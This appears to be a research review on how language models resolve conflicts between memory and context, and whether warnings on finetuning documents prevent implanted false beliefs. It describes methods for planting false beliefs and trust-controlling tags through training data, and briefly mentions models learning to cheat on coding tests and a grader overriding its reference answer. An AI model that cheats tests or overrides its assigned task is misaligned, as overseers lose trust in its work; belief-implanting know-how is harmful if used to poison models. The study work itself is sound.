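Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) point out in *Task Matters* that most earlier results came from questions about a passage, where the model is supposed to follow the passage. They gave six models other tasks using the same conflicting text.

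The researchers first established what each model believed by asking about competing answers in several wordings and keeping only consistent responses. They then paired each belief with a passage that agreed with it, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

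These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on three of the tasks. The first row measures overlap with the correct sentence, and the others give the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer from the passage only | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Answer from memory only | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |

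The conflict barely affected copying, which needs almost no knowledge. In the other two tasks, the signal the model was supposed to ignore interfered with the one it was supposed to use, and this also happened with GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 answered from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one.

In the memory task, plausible passages misled all six models more than implausible ones did. Elsewhere, the effect of plausibility was inconsistent. When answering from the passage only, Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer more often when it was implausible (38% of the time, versus 29% when plausible), while Qwen2.5-14B gave it more often when it was plausible (70% versus 42%).

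In another task, the models read an agreeing passage and a contradicting one and had to report both answers. All six scored higher when the contradiction was implausible, by about 2 to 13 points. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't simply accept whatever sounds credible. It could also mean that absurd contradictions are easier to detect, which makes models more likely to report both sides.

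Giving reasons for the contradiction made it more persuasive. When an explanation was added to the plausible passage, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 42.2% when the model was supposed to follow the passage and fell from 18.4% to 6.4% when it was supposed to ignore the passage. This fits Jian Xie and colleagues' finding about convincing evidence.

A model's prior knowledge can also override an answer key. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade responses against a reference answer. When the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, the reference answer was "Yes". The response agreed but, following its source passage, recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That was sensible medical judgment, but GPT-4o's task was to compare the response with the reference answer.

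### A proposed reconciliation

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the literature mixes three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees one document, and whether it follows the document depends on the document's quality. In the second, the model also has its own answer, and the outcome depends on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

The tests used 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and a single false sentence as the document. The number of Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how well known each fact was. To create the second situation, the model answered the question first, and the next message said "New source disagrees" and gave the false sentence. For the third, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer,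 in percent:

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, famous facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
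| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Four of the five models followed a single sentence that contradicted a fact, almost regardless of how famous the fact was. Fame mattered much more once a model had committed to an answer, except with Gemini. DeepSeek's figures in that condition are low partly because it hedged about a quarter of the time, giving neither answer.

These results support the distinction between the second and third situations better than they support the role of coherence in the first. An unsupported sentence alone brought most models close to 100%, so fluent evidence could add little. The difference between Longpre's results and Xie's may therefore be partly due to the models as well as the passages. The study didn't vary coherence, so it can't settle this.

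Many of the conflicts were also weak. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often contradicted a wrong answer. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right.

The third situation is close to a discrediting header. The prompt warned that the document "may contain errors" and told the model to use its own knowledge. The warning and the instruction always appeared together, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect. This prompt may help explain why GPT-5.5 resisted the document so well here when GPT-5.2 did so badly in Sun and colleagues' memory task. Sun and colleagues also used longer passages and took many of their questions from Wan and colleagues' collection of controversies, where a model's memory may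 be closer to opinion than fact.

### How the fact and the wording affect the outcome

*Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models, and the results mostly support the idea that models are less likely to follow the text when it contradicts something they remember strongly. Larger models kept the remembered answer more often, but some of the smaller ones didn't know the answers to begin with. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name a single book's author even without a conflict.

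Models also tended to keep learned facts about frequently mentioned countries. Pythia-12B gave the real capital 11% of the time for the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% for the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-32B didn't show this pattern (11% and 9%), perhaps because its much larger training set covers rarely mentioned countries well too.

The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. After reading a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never chose the real capital when the prompt asked a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?", but it chose the real capital 95% of the time when the prompt began "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A source label also adds words to the prompt, so an experiment needs several phrasings to separate the effect of the label's meaning from the effect of its wording.

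A weak model can miss the difference between "is London" and "is not London". Pythia-12B preferred London to Warsaw, or the equivalent for another country, in 51% of cases after the false statement and 9% after the denial. The smallest Pythia model did so in 96% and 97% of cases, apparently because the name was in the prompt. A discrediting header would presumably have little effect on such a model.

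A fact's stability also matters. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which altered text overrode permanent facts more easily than facts that change over time. The opposite would be preferable, because new information is much more likely to be right about a current office-holder than about a date of birth. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often editors had revised the relevant database entry, but nearly all the facts in that study were stable.

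### Labels on claims that the model believes false

Few experiments put a credible or discredited source label on a claim that contradicts memory. The most direct is *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). It tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. The researchers then added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most tempting. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

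All of these attributions moved the models toward the wrong answer, and the credible ones did so far more often than the user's own belief. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the professor's. A lookup tool's answer was particularly influential, but in most models it had nearly as much effect when the user merely reported the tool's output, so the description of the source seems to matter more than the channel the answer comes through.

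Shapira and colleagues also gave models a source's track record. The models followed its wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, as the odds formula predicts. Following such a source can be reasonable. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer against any other option by 81, if its errors are spread evenly. A model would need very high confidence in its own answer to justify keeping it. At 20% accuracy, the factor is only 2.25.

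The models differed widely in how readily they deferred to a suggested answer. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the answer of a credible source 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27%. Even if Sonnet accepted every correct suggestion, it must have accepted about 95% of the wrong ones. However, the suggestions were one-line claims, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not check the claims by reasoning.

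Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used longer texts and facts that the models knew better. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then showed it misleading text attributed to sources of low (such as friends), medium (blogs) or high credibility (academic papers and famous news outlets). Qwen3-30B was less accurate under the medium and high labels than under the low one.

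The label lowered accuracy more when the fact was poorly anchored, meaning that the model often failed related questions. With one misleading text in the prompt, the four models in the study answered 85–88% of questions correctly for the best-anchored third or so of facts, and 75–80% for the worst-anchored. An ideal predictor would show the same pattern if related knowledge makes a memory more certain.

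These models resisted much better than those in the single-sentence experiments. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues made their contradictory texts by taking true statements about the right answer and replacing its name with the wrong answer's name, much as Longpre and colleagues had done. The remaining details still pointed to the right answer. Other texts in the study contained only true statements about the wrong answer, so they didn't contradict the models' memory.

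Asking Qwen3 to reason before answering cut its accuracy on well-anchored facts from 85% to 66%, while asking it to reconsider its answer afterwards raised accuracy to 90%.

Not every label has such an effect. The models tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable news outlets when revising a number they had just given. A professor and a friend are different kinds of source, but a newspaper's name may give a model little information about a particular figure. A model can also identify the better source without acting on that information. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99–100% of the time, but swapping the records changed their choices by at most four percentage points. That test didn't specifically examine conflicts between the sources and the models'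 memory.

With real documents, it is hard to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the writing. Augenstein reports that models checking claims made more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because that text is assertive and discusses the claim directly. Whether a text referred to outside sources had little to do with how much a model used it. She also found that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read, so models may resist contradictory text less often in practice than they did in some of these experiments.

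There is less evidence on headers that discredit the text. The closest example in these experiments is a source with 20% accuracy, but its answers are still better than guesses among ten options. By the odds formula, a believable warning above a false claim should make the model more likely to answer from memory, and the same warning above a true claim should rarely make it reject a well-known fact. Germani and Spitale's experiment partly tests the second case, because their models agreed less with statements they had written themselves when the label named a Chinese author. But those statements were mostly political and social opinions, and a model's agreement with an opinion is easier to change than its answer to a factual question, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

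### Memory and context inside the network

Jin and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads, which they called memory heads, mainly bring in remembered facts, while others, which they called context heads, mainly carry information from the prompt. They proposed resolving conflicts by disabling or altering the unwanted kind. A header could in principle work by strengthening one group relative to the other.

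Li and colleagues (2025) later found, as Fouilhé and colleagues report, that a head can switch between the two roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Altering a single head may therefore push the model toward its memory in one prompt and toward the text in another, and the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the favored answer at each layer and found that the remembered answer and the answer stated in the text clearly separate only in the second half of the network.

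In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to giving in to a user's unsupported opinion, excluding those that mattered for ordinary answers. The models then deferred less to users, and their general abilities hardly changed. But the models also followed experts, textbooks and tools less, even when the source was correcting a mistake.

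When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviors depend on only some of the same weights. Making a model more resistant to false claims attributed to a trusted source may therefore also make it ignore true ones.

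## Does a warning above a training document stop the model believing it?

When researchers finetune a model on documents that tell a false story, a warning at the top of each one usually does little to stop the model from later repeating the story as fact. The same model will mostly reject the story if it reads the document in a prompt. Putting the denial inside the sentence that makes the claim works much better, as does arranging the training so that the model doesn't need to learn the claim.

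A model tested after training doesn't have the header or the body in its context when it answers, unlike the models in the experiments with prompts.

### Implanting a belief and testing for it

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. Slocum and colleagues used, for example, the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the description gave background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each, that assumed the description was true. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

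A direct question shows only whether the model can repeat the claim, so the researchers also tested whether it used the claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue with it for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, but some of the egregious ones did not.

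Direct questions alone can be misleading. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 sentences for each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. They then played games in which each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games. That was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after matching training on true sentences.

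Those models were trained on bare sentences. Slocum and colleagues found that a belief carries over to indirect questions much better when it is taught through varied documents than through paraphrases, so beliefs implanted with varied documents were probably deeper. But a belief rate is hard to interpret unless we know which questions were used to measure it.

In Slocum and colleagues' standard method, every document opened with a header, a short, meaningless tag excluded from the loss. Models trained without the tag tended to bring up the implanted claim in largely unrelated conversations. Adding it made them do this less often, but they believed the claim about as strongly. A header can therefore influence when a model mentions a claim without changing whether the model believes it.

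### Ed Sheeran wins the 100 meters

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of warnings, reported in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document to warn that its content was false. One of these warnings, quoted in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), includes the sentence "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

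They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim and asked it 50 questions. The questions were of several kinds, including some designed to catch a model that was only parroting the claim. These are the average belief rates:

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
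| Training on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings reduced belief by less than four points, although the model mostly understood them when it read the documents in a prompt.

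Belief in the claim remained about as high when Mayne and colleagues added a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned it, which suggests that the earlier warnings didn't fail because they were too far away. Korbak and colleagues had found that labels on every sentence worked better than one label per document, but they measured what a model writes when the label is present, whereas Mayne and colleagues' model answers without it.

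Corrections were better than warnings at stopping the model from believing false claims. The correction that Noah Lyles had actually won the race, for example, gave the model a competing answer to who won. The model still believed the more plausible claims most.

The biggest improvement came from new documents that described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The remaining 7% belief was for an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who the documents said was not a dentist. The model denied he was a dentist in open-ended answers, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on "Holloway is not a dentist" thousands of times had linked the name to the profession. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

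This comparison changes more than the position of the denial. In the original documents, everything except the warnings supported the claim, while the new documents treated it as a myth throughout, so it isn't clear how well a denial within the sentence would work if the rest of the document still supported the claim.

Four other kinds of label also failed, including one that called the claim fiction and one that gave it a 3% chance of being true. Mayne and colleagues tested these on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its average belief rate rose from 12.0% before training to above 97% with every label, even when the label surrounded each relevant sentence. Warnings also failed with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

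Warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning bad behavior. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each below a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model behaved badly about as often as when it was trained without the warnings, especially on questions similar to the training data. Some other models didn't show this effect.

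### Disclaimers on plausible and absurd claims

Slocum and colleagues had already found that a one-sentence disclaimer weakened belief only in egregious falsehoods. To make the disclaimer harder to miss, they also tried calling the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan" and adding a preamble that listed which parts were false, but neither reduced belief in the more plausible claims. Disclaimers in chat conversations, placed before the user's question or the assistant's answer, had the same limited effect.

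In one experiment, teaching the model about synthetic document finetuning beforehand didn't help either. After training on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method, it came to believe the false claims as readily as before.

Belief also hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions vouching for the claims were famous, invented or missing. Models that choose between passages in a prompt do respond to such names, at least when they appear as source labels. In this experiment, the names were in the body of the documents, and each version of the training set used one kind of name throughout, so the model never had to choose between a famous source and an unknown one.

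The two studies seem to disagree about absurd claims, since Mayne and colleagues' warnings had little effect even on average across claims as strange as Sheeran's gold medal. This may be because the claims were absurd in different ways. Slocum and colleagues' egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradict much of what a model has learned, while the Sheeran story mainly contradicts the result of one race, plus some general knowledge about singers. Belief in the egregious falsehoods was also fragile without any disclaimer, which made it easier to weaken. But this explanation is only a guess, because the studies used different models and documents.

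One of Slocum and colleagues' variations did prevent belief completely. They trained the model on conversations that opened with a list of the false facts and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe any category of claim. A similar instruction above ordinary documents prevented belief in the egregious claims but not in all the others.

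### What the training loss rewards

Suppose a training document opens with a warning and later says "the gold medal in the 100 meters went to Ed Sheeran". A model that gave "Ed Sheeran" a low probability because the claim is false would have a higher loss. Even a model that understood the warning perfectly should predict "Ed Sheeran", because it would expect the false story to continue. The loss rewards predicting the document's text, whether or not it is true.

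There are two ways for the model to get better at this prediction. It can learn that Sheeran won the race, or it can learn that Sheeran won in documents that carry a warning. These invented numbers show the probability of "Ed Sheeran" in each case:

| What the model learned | In a document with a warning | In a plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran won | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sheeran won in documents with a warning | 0.9 | 0.01 |

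On the training documents, both models have the same loss for this prediction, −log 0.9, or about 0.105. They differ only on questions without a warning, and the training set contains no such questions. Similarly, if an encyclopedia address never appears above slang in the training set, two models can have the same training loss but treat that combination differently.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict documents without believing their claims. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents that claimed Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and carried repeated warnings, along with 150 open-ended questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, which had not been trained on the claim and so denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model learned to predict the documents but still denied the eruption when asked. Its loss on new documents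 of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same final loss as without the added questions.

Mayne and colleagues then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, and the belief rate rose quickly. So the model can represent the claim as false while predicting the documents equally well, but ordinary training moves it away from that solution. They call this an inductive bias, a tendency to learn one solution over others that fit the data equally well. They do not establish what causes it.

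Perhaps the first solution requires a smaller change to the model. Both solutions require it to connect Sheeran with the race, but the second also requires it to suppress that connection whenever the warning is missing. The warnings do little to train this, because after thousands of documents the model can predict them as a standard opening without relating them to the story.

A denial within the sentence removes this shortcut, because the model must predict the denial as part of the statement about Sheeran. After "Ed Sheeran did", the next word is "not", so a model that has stored the claim as true will predict the sentence badly.

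Penman suggests that a warning may also fail because it contains far fewer tokens than the document. This seems less likely given Mayne and colleagues' documents with repeated warnings, which averaged 1,684 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500. If Mayne and colleagues started with documents of similar length, most of the text must have been warnings, and the warnings still failed.

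### When the model doesn't need to learn the claim

In a short experiment left out of the paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and the whole document in the assistant's reply, then trained the model only on the reply. The model did not acquire the belief at all, even though it trained on every word of the document. The claim was already in the context, so the model could presumably copy it from there instead of storing it in its weights.

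Copying could also explain why the instruction to pretend worked. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction puts the model in a role, and training then changes the role but not the model's ordinary beliefs. But their instruction also listed the false facts, so the model could have copied them from it. Their longer disclaimer summarized the false facts too, yet it didn't stop the model believing plausible ones. Copying can explain that only if the loss included the disclaimer, because the model would then have had to learn the facts to predict it. Testing a version of the instruction that doesn't list the facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

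Sutradhar and Roger use a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose. They state the fact in an unscored tag to teach a model to believe whatever the tag contains.

In inoculation prompting, a related method, developers train a model on examples of bad behavior with a prompt instructing it to behave that way, then remove the prompt when people use the model. Researchers at Anthropic found that this kept a model from learning to cheat on coding tests while it still learned to solve the problems. The prompt had to include an explicit instruction to cheat, and irrelevant changes to it had a much smaller effect. The researchers think the instruction removes the pressure to learn the behavior, since a model that follows instructions will already cheat when told to. A disclaimer doesn't instruct the model to produce the false story, so the model still has to learn to produce it.

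*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also found that the framing of the training data affects how deeply a model believes a false fact. Some of its datasets contained instructions to assert the fact, while others described a world in which the fact was true. Most of the models trained on the second kind came to believe it.

Inoculation prompts and warnings both try to limit what a model learns from bad examples by putting text above them, yet inoculation usually works fairly well and warnings usually fail. Vladimir Ivanov discusses this apparent contradiction in an essay, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*. He notes that the contrast is often less stark than the headline results suggest. In one experiment, inoculation reduced cheating from 79% to 37%, still far above the 0.2% rate before training, and the warnings on bad conversations in *Negation Neglect* had a partial effect.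 Another possible explanation is that text above an example limits how far the lesson spreads to other behavior, but not how well the model learns the example itself, which is what the belief tests mostly measure.

### A replication, and some doubts

Penman repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, using Mayne and colleagues' documents about Sheeran and the dentist, and added two sets of new subjects. The table gives the share of answers in which the trained model treated the claim as false:

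| Training documents | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |

Warnings made no consistent difference. The 30% for the dentist has a margin of 20 points either way, so it doesn't show that warnings made things worse. Training on the new sets was also much shorter, with one paragraph and five paraphrases per subject, so the effect doesn't depend on thousands of documents about one claim. However, the people and things were invented, so the model had no prior knowledge that could have contradicted the documents.

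Clément Dumas has posted 24 finetuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B from a follow-up that varies the learning rate and compares a raw text predictor with a chat model. The page doesn't include belief rates, but more results may follow.

Language models may know that Harry Potter isn't real because the web is full of pages that discuss it as a series of books and films, rather than because of labels on the novels. These pages resemble documents that deny a claim directly. One of the researchers recalled that when they mixed equal numbers of supporting documents and direct denials, belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero. So the fact that models read an enormous amount of fiction in pretraining without believing it may not show that they heed labels.

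Retracted scientific papers offer a more natural test, because the retracted version often differs from the original only by a notice at the top. In rough early checks, Mayne and colleagues found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like the same effect, but they didn't treat it as firm evidence because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction.

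Some readers suspect that the training method causes the effect. These experiments train on a narrow set of documents, whereas pretraining mixes each document with millions of others. Most of them also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Mayne and colleagues varied the number of added weights and got similar results, but their largest setting was still far from training the whole network. Ivanov points out that repeated warnings worked somewhat better with fewer training steps. Nobody has yet run the experiment with full pretraining, so the effect may be weaker there.

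Suspicion can't explain why the models learned correctly from "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" but wrongly from a warning followed by the claim that he did. Others have argued that a model may be right to become suspicious, just as a sensible reader might think a scandal more likely if a government suddenly issues a detailed denial of one that nobody has heard of. But that reader should be equally suspicious of both versions of the Sheeran denial.

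### Novelists, experts and better repairs

The wording of the warning may matter. In an informal follow-up, a researcher compared a plain statement that the document was false with two alternatives of roughly equal length. One attributed the document to a known fiction writer, and the other had a credible expert deny the claim. The plain statement did very little to reduce the model's belief, while both alternatives reduced it significantly. The researcher suggested that this is because training data includes experts correcting mistakes and novels with authors, but few documents that open by saying everything below is false.

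The experiment used only one claim, though, so it couldn't show whether the model had learned to heed the label or just to disbelieve that claim. The researcher largely agreed when someone raised this objection. Any mention of athletics or medals in the warning seemed to make a large difference. A warning that discusses the race is partly a correction, and corrections had already worked better than general warnings in *Negation Neglect*. So there isn't yet good evidence that a novelist's name or an expert's authority helps in itself.

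Penman changed the training procedure instead of the text. A small additional network, called Goggles, adjusts the updates that the documents make to the model's weights. Penman trained it to make updates that would produce answers similar to those from a copy of the model that had been told the documents were fictional. Goggles then worked on documents it had never seen, which contained no warnings. The resulting models treated the Sheeran story as false in 94% of answers and the dentist as fictional in 76%. On the two sets of new subjects, the figures were 89% and 94%.

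Another version taught the model that a research organization had planted the documents as a test. When asked about the dentist, the model gave this origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim, and it never mentioned the origin in answers to unrelated questions. This is roughly what a provenance header is supposed to achieve, since the model retains both the claim and its source. But training the additional network took about 190 hours of GPU time, and Penman has tested it only on an 8-billion-parameter model.

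Developers who know which claim is false can rewrite the documents. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model said these arrests had happened. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

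## Can a model be trained to let the tag decide?

A model can largely be trained to let the tag decide. Researchers have trained models to learn more from text marked with one meaningless string than from text marked with another, and to treat most statements inside a particular tag as true. These tags worked where bare warnings had failed, probably because using them helped the model fit its training data. But such a model also tends to follow the tag when the tag is wrong.

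### Random strings as marks of reliability

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a header can gain this kind of influence from training alone. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with made-up aliases. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked an alias to a person by listing a tag, the alias and the person's name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, here "qwerty", was a random six-character string, so it had no meaning before training.

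In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always right, and definitions with another were always wrong. If a right definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, such as "Queen" for "What did xyz do?" A wrong definition might link abc to Socrates, while the answers about abc put that person in the UK. Each definition and its questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across the dataset.

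The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions. For example, it might link bgn to Darwin under the reliable tag and qwe to Curie under the unreliable one. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing either tag, the model answered more accurately about those defined under the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant for questions about a person's life, and larger when they asked for the name behind the alias.

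The model learned different amounts from the two kinds of definition, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this and the training loss was practically the same for both. *Out-of-Context Abduction*, a 2025 paper, interprets the result as an inference about the source, in which the model infers how reliable a tag is from how well the statements carrying it fit the rest of the training data.

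### When the tag and the evidence disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less consistent. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether those definitions agreed with the questions. The tags had more effect as they became more predictive.

The tag outweighed the evidence in a direct test of a conflict during training, where the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions under the good tag more than true definitions under the bad one, even though it had trained on questions that contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. It saw five questions about each alias, and five contradictory answers should easily outweigh odds of 19 to 1, so an ideal reader would have done the opposite. But the model had to gather those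 answers from separate examples, which is much harder than reading them on one page.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the task depends on general knowledge. A model that doesn't know where Socrates lived can't tell that a definition is wrong. But a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed the effect weakly, so it doesn't require general knowledge.

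Word order mattered a lot. When the name came before the alias, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model was very bad at recovering names and the tags made no difference. Language models have a known weakness of this kind, called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

When the tag came at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", it had no effect when the researchers asked for names and only a weak effect on the other questions. This is presumably because the model predicts "Cleopatra" before it reads the tag, so the tag can't affect what it learns from that prediction. For the same reason, a source line at the bottom of a training document may have less influence than a header.

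### A puzzle about unfamiliar tags

The second stage also included definitions under a new tag, absent from the first stage. When the researchers asked for names, the model did better on these definitions than on those under the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the other results, because the reliable tag had always been right and the model had no such evidence for the new one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, but when they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

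The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model learned more under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. It's less clear that the reliable tag increased learning compared with having no track record.

The tag seems to affect the learning itself. With the standard word order, they couldn't identify which tag had accompanied a definition by probing the network's activity during a question. This suggests that the model doesn't store each definition with its tag and check the tag when it answers.

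Evidence for this comes from gradients, which give the direction an example would shift the model's weights. For new aliases under the reliable tag, the gradients of a definition and its questions pointed in more similar directions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The cause of this alignment is uncertain. The effect faded when the model trained on very large batches, but the model's overall accuracy also fell.

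### Two invented news sites

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with readable source names. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source, each of which matched one outlet's description. For the other 20, the model had only the two conflicting descriptions.

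When asked about those 20, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time if the unsourced descriptions had always matched TechNews, 100% if they had matched it in 90% of cases, 92% if in three quarters, and 60% if in half. The model therefore gave TechNews's version almost every time even when that source was wrong in a quarter of cases. This is the best policy for a model that has to pick one answer, but it also reproduces nearly all of the source's errors.

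The famous institutions in Slocum and colleagues' false documents may have made so little difference because nothing else in the finetuning data depended on which institutions were right. Ordinary pretraining may not teach a model which sources to trust either. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, notes that models usually train on documents without metadata, so they must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. Some developers now include source headers in pretraining data, but a model will not have seen a label that a researcher later invents for finetuning.

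### A token that protects facts from junk

A tag unrelated to truth can also control learning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate a minimum number of bits a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did. Models that saw each fact 100 times stored about one bit per parameter at best.

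They then filled seven eighths of the training data with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people. The pool was so large that each person appeared 0.2 times or less on average in a typical run, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. This junk cut the storage of useful facts by up to a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When every useful biography started with a special token, storage fell by only a factor of two.

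The table compares storage of useful facts with 100 exposures and no junk:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk, no token | Junk, token on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | No loss |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | not reported |

By these figures, a 100-million-parameter model that could store about 100 million bits from clean data might store only 5 million with the junk added, and 50 million with both the junk and the token.

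The model had to learn on its own that the token marked facts that would come up again. Repeated junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, so the damage came from facts that appeared too rarely to learn. The token also helped when it marked the junk instead of the useful text. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that random strings speed up training as well as web addresses do, since in both cases the string only has to separate groups of documents.

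The junk biographies weren't false, so this experiment doesn't test a conflict between a header and the text below it. By the same logic, a token above frequently repeated propaganda would presumably help a model store it.

The factors of 20 and two may be very different for another mixture of training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), also using invented biographies, later found that when most of the data comes from other sources, the knowledge a model acquires from a small, fact-rich source can jump abruptly as the model or that source's share of the data grows.

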